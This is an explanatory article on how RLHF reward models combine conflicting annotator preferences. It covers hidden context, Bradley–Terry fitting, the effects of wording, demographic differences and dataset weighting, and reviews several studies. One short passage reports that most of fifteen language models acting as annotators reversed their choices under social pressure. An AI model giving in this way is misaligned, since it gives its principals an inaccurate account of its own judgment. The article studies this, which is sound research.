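# How preference models aggregate people who disagree: hidden context and the implicit voting rule

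## What is hidden context in a model of human preferences?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two things people will choose. In language model training, it is usually a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt one numerical score. Developers fit the scores to the choices of annotators, who compare responses two at a time. Hidden context is anything that affected those choices but is not given to the model as input, such as who was answering, what instructions they had, what they knew, or how tired they were. Annotators who differ in these ways will often choose differently, but the model must still give each response a single score. Fitting the model therefore combines their conflicting choices by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule.

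### From choices to a trained language model

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, annotators read prompts with two responses each and mark the better response, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. Third, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

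The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model trained hard enough on a stand-in drifts into odd behaviour that happens to score well. So the last step includes a penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, write the quantity that training maximises as

average score − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over responses have moved from the old ones. A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.) At the exact optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), so a modest gap between two scores can become a very large gap in behaviour. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO),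 trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, using a score implied by how much more probable each response has become. DPO does not escape the problem of conflicting annotators; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it inherits the problem whole.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert's September 2026 edition places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers still use preference data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists such data among the model's training text, without breaking it down by whose preferences it records.

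### One judge, one true score, some noise

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a chosen over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The formula is older than its name: Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered in 1952.

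Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice they minimise

loss = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

summed over all comparisons. A comparison in which the chosen response already leads by 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss. One in which it trails by 2 adds about 2.13, so the fit works hardest on the choices that the current scores get wrong.

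Why should choices follow a curve like this at all? The classic answer comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Show someone the same two handwriting specimens on several days and the verdict will sometimes change. Thurstone supposed that each specimen has a fixed place on the observer's scale of excellence, that the excellence perceived on a given occasion fluctuates around that place, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at the moment. The share of verdicts for one specimen then measures how far apart the two lie. If the fluctuations are normal and independent, with means μ and standard deviations s, the formula is

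P(a chosen over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replace the normal noise with noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), equally spread for every item, and *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives Bradley–Terry as the result. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost identically. They also share a picture of where inconsistent answers come from: a single judge, a single true value for each item, and random error.

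### Choices that depend on something unseen

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, drop that picture for a more general one. They write u(a,z) for the utility of response a in context z, that is, how much the response is worth to the person choosing, given everything about the situation that the reward model does not receive. The context z varies from one comparison to the next according to some probability distribution. Once z is fixed the choice is fixed too, and chance enters only to break ties:

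O(a,b,z) = 1 if u(a,z) > u(b,z), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise

Since z is missing from the data, even unlimited comparisons can reveal only the average of these outcomes,

p(a,b) = average of O(a,b,z) over z

which is the win probability of a against b. Each context puts a 1 or a 0 into that average regardless of whether the person mildly preferred a or desperately needed it. The strength of the preference has gone before any averaging starts.

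Other papers use slightly different setups. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own Gumbel noise and averages the resulting choice probabilities across annotators. An annotator with a mild preference then has a choice probability closer to 50%, so the average retains some information about the strength of preferences, but the reward model still receives only that average.

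Siththaranjan and colleagues describe four sources of the hidden context z. The simplest is a fact that the annotator knows and the model lacks, such as the date, if people want different answers in different months.

A second source is a change of objective. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot responses, has one part in which annotators chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the more harmless one. Merging the parts removes the record of which criterion was behind each choice. But context is hidden only to the extent that the input doesn't reveal it. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the merged data, the models could often infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers had to relabel half the data under the opposite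 criterion to remove this clue.

Hidden context can also come from differences between people, in which case z is the annotator's identity. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes real datasets as pools of anonymous annotators with very different tastes, values and expertise. When z is the annotator's identity, the win probability is a vote share, which makes voting theory useful here.

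The last source is irrational or noisy choice. If z is a fresh normal disturbance for each response, so that u(a,z) = μ(a) + z(a), we get Thurstone's model as a special case. Hidden context can also include less regular kinds of error. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists habit, fatigue, the setting of the choice and deliberate strategy as reasons why a choice may not reveal a preference, and cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifts during the day. Such fatigue biases answers in one direction, so collecting more answers does not cancel it out.

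### The grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on customer feedback. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else. The paper suggests 80% as the share of high-income users but gives no utilities, so the utilities below are invented.

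| Group | Share of annotators | Utility of including grant information | Utility of leaving it out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income students | 20% | 10 | 0 | include |
| High-income students | 80% | −1 | 0 | leave out |
| Average utility | | 1.2 | 0 | |

Including the information has the higher average utility: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, against 0. Yet 80% of the answers go against it. Let d be the score for leaving the information out minus the score for including it. The average loss per comparison is

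−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.8. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward model prefers to leave the grant out, and a million more comparisons from the same population would only pin down the 1.39 more precisely.

The reinforcement learning step can then make things worse for the minority. Suppose the language model starts equally likely to include or omit the information. At the optimum, the odds of omitting it are 4^β to 1. With β = 1, the assistant omits it 80% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. With β = 3, the odds are 64 to 1, so a fifth of the users want the information but get it in fewer than 2% of conversations.

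If a student writes in the prompt that her family has little money, z is no longer hidden. A flexible enough reward model could then learn to score the grant information highly for her and poorly for others. The failure in the example depends on the prompts not including this information.

Annotators have a majority preference for a over b when p(a,b) is above one half. A Condorcet winner is a response with a majority preference over each other response. With only two responses, omitting the grant is the Condorcet winner, and the fitted score agrees with the majority. With three or more, the score can disagree with the majority because the standard fit ranks responses by their average win probability, a rule known as the Borda count. There may also be no Condorcet winner. For example, if three annotators rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b,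 two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

### Why disagreement is not error around one true score

Halpern and colleagues describe the standard practice as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a common truth. This is reasonable when annotators are judging which of two summaries gets a date wrong. It makes little sense for the grant, because there is no true value between 10 and −1 that both groups of students are trying to estimate.

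Data that pool anonymous annotators, each asked once, cannot show whether the 80% figure came from noise or disagreement. If it came from noise, four in five of the low-income students would switch sides when asked again, and the 80% would measure how much better one response is. If it came from disagreement, none of them would switch, and the 80% would measure the share of annotators who prefer that response.

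A headcount omits how much each student gains or loses, which the average depends on. If we replace the invented 10 with an unknown positive value v, the average utility of including the information is 0.2v − 0.8, which is positive only if v is above 4. But the students make the same choices whether v is 1 or 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

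One common refinement lets annotators differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews a version in which each annotator has a parameter for how closely their choices track a shared underlying score. This helps with careless annotators but would do harm in the grant example. If the majority's order is the shared one and the parameter cannot go below zero, the best fit would give the low-income students a reliability of zero and treat their perfectly consistent choices as coin flips.

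Disagreement sometimes produces patterns of choices that Bradley–Terry noise could not. Hamilton and colleagues give a condition that every Bradley–Terry model satisfies: for any three items, p(a,b) × p(b,c) × p(c,a) must equal p(a,c) × p(c,b) × p(b,a). For the three annotators with rotating rankings, the first product is 8/27 and the second is 1/27, so no set of scores reproduces their pooled choices, even though none of them made an error. The best fit scores all three responses equally and predicts an even split on every pair, but the real split is two to one.

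A good fit, on the other hand, is weak evidence that people agree. The grant data fit perfectly, but data on any single pair would. Thurstone saw the risk in 1927, when he extended his law from one observer to a group and called the extension safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, covering all 210 pairs of 21 groups. He had deliberately left the students mixed in religion and origin. The shares calculated from his fitted scale differed from the observed shares by 3 percentage points on average, while repeating a question changed the observed share by about 2. The largest average error, 6 points, was for Jews. Jewish students made up 15% of the undergraduates he asked, prejudice against them was common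 among the rest, and Thurstone thought the distribution of attitudes there "might even be bimodal". He counted the 3-point average error as a success for his method, and as a prediction of vote shares it was one. But a single scale had fitted a divided group nearly as closely as repeated questions allowed, and even where the error was largest, a probable split between two camps produced an average error of only 6 points.

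## How does the wording of the question change the answers?

Annotators compare two responses by answering a specific question, such as which is more helpful, which is less harmful, or which they prefer. In a standard reward model, that question is part of the hidden context z, and so are the order of the options and the rating scale. The designer controls all three, unlike an annotator's income or mood.

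Suppose a user asks how to fast for a week. Response a gives a day-by-day plan, and response b advises seeing a doctor first. When the question is which response is more helpful, 90% of annotators choose a. When it is which response is less harmful, 30% do. (The figures are invented.) If a share m of the comparisons used the helpfulness question, the win probability is

p(a,b) = 0.9m + 0.3(1 − m)

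With m = 0.5 this comes to 60%, and the fitted model puts a ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With m = 0.2 it comes to 42%, and the model puts b ahead by 0.32. The ranking flips at m = 1/3, though no annotator has changed their mind. The fit treats each wording as a bloc of voters whose size is the number of comparisons the designer requested with that wording.

### Can a designer justify the mixture?

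That depends on the annotators' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts, including what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, so that their decision gives designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree with it.

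Different wordings tend to suit different roles for annotators. "Which best fits company policy?" asks them to judge on the designers' behalf. Asking whether most people would find a text offensive has them report what others think, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it gives them a vote. Someone can find a joke harmless, believe that most people would object to it, and still want the system to be able to tell it.

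If annotators extend the designers' judgment, mixing helpfulness and harmlessness questions is defensible so long as the designers chose the mixture to express how they weigh the two. If m came out at 0.2 because harmlessness comparisons were cheaper to collect, it doesn't reflect any such judgment. If annotators supply evidence, averaging over two phrasings of one question is good practice because the quirks of each phrasing partly cancel, but averaging over two different questions doesn't estimate anything in particular. The mixture is hardest to defend if annotators hold authority. A representative group of people may have some standing to decide, but that doesn't justify giving each wording a share of the vote, and a designer who sets m can decide the result. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of annotation and building a suitable pipeline for each.

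Even when the wording stays the same, annotators may be answering different questions. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that annotators' answers often don't reflect genuine preferences, points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could answer with perfect consistency, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret it differently.

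Companies try to prevent this by telling annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) looked for such instructions in OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They concluded that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate deployed systems from the standpoint of people with differing values.

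### What happens when only the wording changes

The cleanest experiment used paths through a grid instead of texts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people how many points each object was worth in a delivery game, then showed them pairs of short routes. They randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The second was about "better immediate outcomes" and was meant to favour the route that collected more points along the way. The third was about "better decision-making" and was meant to favour the route closer to the best possible play.

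The wording about outcomes moved answers slightly in the intended direction (p < 0.05), while the wording about decision-making had no significant effect. In a follow-up with ten people per question and some random events in the game, neither reworded question significantly moved answers towards its target, and one moved them significantly towards a rule it wasn't written for. Since everyone had learned the same point values, wording seems to have affected how people turned those values into a choice. Training people beforehand to apply a particular rule worked much better, with ten people per group and p < 0.01 for both rules. We can't know from this experiment whether that carries over to text, but if it does, an annotator's training may matter more than the wording of the question.

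Ghafouri and colleagues tested texts in a small survey. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Within each pair, the prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. The paper also reports that about 13% of participants (two people) moved by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two people moving across the entire scale would change a fifteen-person average by only 13.2 points. The rest would have to come from smaller shifts, mostly in one direction, among the other thirteen. The researchers say they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment.

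Their larger, more informative analysis uses the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US-based annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The analysis includes three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent.

| Pair of prompts | People who rated both | Average harm ratings (0–100) | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
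| Finding security flaws in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of the annotators gave very different ratings to the two security prompts, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. This distorts a score fitted to pooled answers far less than the change in the reactor pair, where the average fell by 15 points. Even the cause of that fall is uncertain, because someone might reasonably find the higher-rated prompt, which asked for steps to raise reactivity while "ignoring alarms", worse than a request for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so we don't know how many of the 30-point gaps would have appeared without any rewording. Repetition alone can produce large gaps, as in PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri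 and colleagues examined, where one annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The best-known result in their paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators per prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the harm rating passes 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The appendix doesn't give the denominator that would turn either count into 18.6%. It also doesn't report how many labels would flip after dropping half the annotators at random, which matters because close votes will flip under almost any change to the pool.

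A deeper problem is that the measure can label annotators inconsistent for rating different prompts differently. It takes the variance of an annotator's ratings across different prompts on one theme and divides it by the variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings. Someone who rates a question about a chief executive's degree near 0 and a request for schoolchildren's personal details near 100 looks inconsistent if both fall under privacy, however firmly they hold both views. The more inconsistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, so filtering them out removed the more lenient half and made the labels stricter. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but it is the difference between the two halves. Going from all annotators to the stricter half would shift the mean by about half as much.) Ghafouri and colleagues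 leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Position can also affect people's choices, even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

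Using language models as annotators doesn't remove such effects. Wu had fifteen models choose between responses and then sent each a follow-up message. When the message calmly attributed the wrong choice to the model, nine of the fifteen accepted it at most 1.5% of the time. When the message applied social pressure instead, the thirteen models with a clean protocol gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

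### Do people have a preference before someone asks?

Psychologists who follow Paul Slovic hold that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. In the classic evidence that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. They also choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". If annotators construct preferences this way, then switching from comparisons to ratings, or rewriting the instructions, changes their preferences as well as how those preferences are recorded.

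In Wu's experiment, fifty annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. But the page showed neither the alternative nor a label, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Someone could forget which text they picked and still have had a reason for picking it. In some of the unnoticed cases, the justification still matched the original choice. The experiment is good evidence about how far to trust annotators' explanations, but weaker evidence about whether they would choose differently if asked again.

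Defenders of the standard model can reply that unstable answers may still reflect a stable preference. Someone who picks a over b on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for a, and models like Thurstone's were built to recover it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such data can be defensible, and that people probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. Their results on the security prompts also support this reply, since the two averages differed by about a point even though individual answers swung.

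The best answer to this is that the 75% depends on the occasions as well as the person. Thurstone could treat the variation between occasions as natural, but here a designer writes the questions. In the fasting example, a different mixture changes 60% to 42%, and the answers don't show which mixture is right. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a noise model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference. An annotator torn between two good reasons and one who doesn't care both choose each option half the time. Treating both as a tie in the fitted score does little harm, but a developer who reads every split as a conflict of values will misread the indifferent annotator.

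None of these studies asked the same annotators an identical question twice and a reworded version once, which would best separate the two explanations by showing whether rewording changes answers more than repetition does. Judging by the averages alone, noise is enough to explain the results for the Goldman Sachs and security prompts. Explaining the reactor results also requires either a framing effect or a real difference between the two requests.

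### Making the context an input

Whichever account is right, a reward model can stop averaging over a context if it receives that context as input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, split the job in two: work out the context, then score the responses within it. They also show how the errors from the two steps combine. Let D(z) be the true difference in utility between two responses in context z, and P(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. The overall difference D is the average of D(z) weighted by P(z). With hats for the model's estimates,

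|D − D̂| ≤ Σ P(z) |D(z) − D̂(z)| + Σ |D̂(z)| |P(z) − P̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in scoring within each context, and the second is the error in guessing the context, which counts more where the estimated gap between the responses is large. The bound follows from adding and subtracting Σ P(z)D̂(z) and applying the triangle inequality.

In the fasting example, fitting each question separately gives gaps of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for helpfulness and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for harmlessness. If these are correct and each question should get half the weight, D is 0.67. A model that gets both gaps right but gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 produces −0.24 instead. Its error of 0.91 comes entirely from the second sum, and it ranks the wrong response first.

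Keeping the contexts separate also lets the designer choose how to combine them. At m = 0.3, the pooled fit puts b ahead because a wins only 48% of the answers, but the weighted average of the two separate gaps favours a by 0.07. That average is meaningful only if the Bradley–Terry model holds within each question, so that 90% reflects a strong preference and not just a large majority.

The designer knows which wording each annotator saw, so there is no need to guess it during training, and it is easy to record. Someone must still decide which question to optimise the finished system for, or how to weight several questions, but they would then make that decision openly instead of letting it depend on how many comparisons were ordered for each question.

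To test whether reward models use context when they have it, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in pairs, so that each preference reverses under the paired context. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one response suits a reader who wants nutrition and history while the other suits a reader who wants economics. Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as the design intended. Adding a one-sentence criterion raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 51.0% to 86.7%, and training on examples of this kind raised it to 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1%. These are synthetic preferences with easy answers, although people agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a check of 100 examples from each version of the dataset.

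Models followed the context less reliably when it conflicted with how they usually rate responses. The researchers took human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and added an instruction to rate bad responses higher. A model that followed this instruction should mostly have differed from the original choices. The specially trained model still matched 51.8% of them, and GPT-4 Turbo matched 39.3%.

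The Chatbot Arena data also suggest that finding the context is the harder step when nobody has recorded it. The trained model agreed with 77.2% of the human choices without any context. A context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two responses raised this only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, its guess raised agreement to 90.9%. This is not a fair test, because such a context can leak the answer, but it shows how much of the choice a well-informed description could account for. Guessing was easier with several choices from the same source. For five invented user profiles, a description inferred from 32 example choices gave 76.2% agreement, compared with 52.8% without a description and 80.3% with the true profile.

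## How much do answers depend on who is asked?

Recording who an annotator was takes more effort than recording which wording they saw, and most older public datasets left it out. HH-RLHF pools choices from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the choices, and the dataset doesn't show who made each one.

Several newer datasets preserve individual annotators' judgments. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked survey responses from 1,500 people to the scores they gave chatbots in conversations on topics they chose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people and then built a separate dataset, Community Alignment, in which many annotators judged the same prompts. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had every member of a US pool rate the same 350 conversations for safety.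 In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual choices that earlier versions of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, had merged.

| Dataset | Annotators | What they judged | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Responses in their own conversations | 1 per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Sets of four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
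| DICES-350 | 104 in the US, after quality checks | Safety of chatbot conversations | 104 |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India, before quality checks | Safety of chatbot conversations | 60 to 70 |
| MultiPref | Individual choices, no analysis by background | 10,000 pairs of responses | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Individual scores, no analysis by background | 12,000 pairs of responses | 3 to 5 |

### How often people disagree, and over what

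Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all of them reported ties or slight preferences. By that test, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Under a stricter test, which required a significant preference from at least one annotator on each side, the figures were 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release had dropped high-disagreement examples during cleaning.

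The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted what might have split the annotators. These are the main causes they found, and a pair can have several.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
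| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Roughly a fifth of the divided pairs involved an ambiguous task. One prompt, for example, told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command line ready for input. Two annotators who disagreed over these responses may simply have read the request differently, and a clarifying question to the user could have settled which reading was intended.

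The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotator error. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. They could see that one answer about necklaces ran to 356 words and the other to 53, but not whether length was what the annotators cared about. Three of the researchers labelled the same 100 pairs to check their categories and reached only moderate agreement (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was just under 0.6 on each dataset). As in the rewording studies, nobody had annotators judge the same pair twice, so we can't tell a lasting taste for short answers from a passing mood.

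People disagree much less about some criteria than others. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how important various qualities were in a model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

The amount of disagreement also depends on which responses annotators compare, so a dataset can record little disagreement because its responses are too alike. If all four responses to someone grieving are secular, a religious annotator and an atheist may well choose the same one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets of four responses drawn independently from one model included a response with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked the model to write four responses at once that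 "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They also used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer traditional responses, with GPT-4o as the annotator. The trained model beat the original 81% of the time when the training data came from the varied sets, but only 49% of the time, which is no improvement, when it came from one model's independently drawn responses.

### What country, age and gender account for

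Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries, recruited by the polling firm YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. Three responses expressed the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, such as secular versus traditional, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers scored each choice 0, ½ or 1 along the dimension and averaged the scores for each person. These averages varied widely within every country, but their distributions looked similar across the five countries.

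The spread between individuals is weaker evidence of differing values than it seems, because some of it must be due to chance. The scores leave out every prompt where the person picked the default answer, and Americans did that 61% of the time. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions in the main analysis. If those prompts divide evenly between the dimensions, a typical American's position on each one rests on about three choices. Someone who picked at random three times would land within a sixth of the scale from either end in 8 cases out of 27.

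Chance differences largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of people, so the similarity between countries is the firmer finding. It holds for ordinary requests such as travel tips and wedding toasts. The researchers suspect this is why the countries looked alike here but differ on the World Values Survey, which asks about God and abortion. The scores also don't reflect how often people chose the default answer, which was 61% of the time in the US but only 35% in India. Translation may explain part of that gap, since half of the Indian participants read the texts in Hindi.

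PRISM covers age, gender, ethnicity and religion in more detail. Kirk and colleagues estimated how much belonging to a group changed the chance that someone would raise each of 22 topics. Of the estimated effects, 11% were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender.

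A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. Suppose two groups hold 4,000 conversations each, and travel comes up in 3.5% of one group's and 2.5% of the other's. If the conversations are independent, the difference is significant at the 99% level, but knowing someone's group barely helps predict whether they will ask about travel. A different analysis of PRISM suggests that many of the real effects are modest. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts into small neighbourhoods of similar meaning, and 84% of these were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One neighbourhood consisted of prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

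The researchers also ranked 21 language models by how often participants scored each above the others. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Shifts this large can come from small differences in scores when models are closely matched. In random samples of 100 people, chance alone made the order of the top ten unclear. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so regional differences in rank can reflect what people asked about as well as what they like.

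DICES-350 avoids this last problem because everyone rated the same conversations. Aroyo and colleagues recruited evenly across three age bands and four ethnic groups, then compared agreement within ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability, which discounts agreement expected by chance, while White raters agreed most by the share who gave the most popular answer. These measures can diverge when a group calls nearly everything safe, because most of its members then agree on each conversation, but much of that agreement is expected by chance. The comparison also rests on few people, despite the 36,400 sets of ratings. Excluding the 13 multiracial raters, each combination of age and ethnicity had fewer than eight people on average.

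Looking at one demographic trait at a time can also hide differences between raters. In a statistical analysis of safety ratings, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that ethnicity had no effect alone but did when combined with gender or with the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. But the models that included these combinations predicted ratings about as well as simpler models without them.

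The evidence is weakest on politics. PRISM's standard demographic questions and the DICES groupings both omit it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did ask the Community Alignment annotators about their politics, and in the US 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. None of these studies cleanly separates disagreement between groups from disagreement among individuals in the same group. Their results are most consistent with group differences accounting for a small part of the disagreement, but an unknown share of the rest is noise.

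### Why a label is only part of the context

Take a case where the demographic effect is large. One group makes up 70% of annotators and chooses a over b 60% of the time. The other makes up 30% and chooses a 30% of the time. (The figures are invented.) Overall, a wins 51% of the choices. The share of the variance in choices that lies between the groups is

[0.7 × (0.60 − 0.51)² + 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.51)²] / (0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 7.6%

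With a 30-point gap between groups, over 92% of the variance in choices is still within the groups. Knowing an annotator's group raises the accuracy of the best guess about a choice from 51% to 63%. Real gaps may be much smaller than 30 points.

Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Two women of the same age and ethnicity may have had very different experiences, and they may also differ in expertise, patience with long answers, or how they read the prompt. The hidden context z includes all of these differences, and a demographic label only makes some of them more or less likely.

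A reward model that receives the group label can therefore stereotype. For the smaller group in the example, the fitted gap is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, in favour of b. The model applies that gap to every member, even though the group chose a 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning then widens it, as in the grant example. From an even start with β = 3, members of this group get b 93% of the time. A student who mentions her family's income in the prompt gives the model the relevant fact instead of the average that a group label provides. Fitting separate scores to smaller groups or to individuals is meant to reduce this stereotyping, but it requires many choices from each person. The median annotator completed 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment.

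### How the pool sets the weights

Without a label, the reward model fits the pooled figure, which depends on the make-up of the pool:

p(a,b) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

The model scores a above b by ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If the two groups had equal weight, the calculation would be

p(a,b) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

and b would lead by 0.20. The order reverses when the first group's share falls below two-thirds, so a recruiter who ended up with 65% instead of 70% would reverse it without anybody noticing.

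The shares that matter are shares of labels, not of people. If annotator i supplies n(i) labels and chooses a with probability p(i), pooled training fits

p(a,b) = Σ n(i) p(i) / Σ n(i)

Suppose the pool has 70 people from one group and 30 from the other, but each member of the smaller group answers twice as many questions. The first group then supplies only 54% of the labels, the pooled figure drops to 0.46, and b wins. In Community Alignment, the most prolific annotator completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median. The problem is limited in PRISM because each participant was asked for six conversations.

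*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights for how much each person's welfare counts and a separate distribution for how often each person answers each question in training. Pooled training leaves the welfare weights unstated, so the answer frequencies end up serving as weights. A developer who wants people to count equally can divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator supplied. This adds noise, because someone who answered once then counts as much as someone who answered 249 times.

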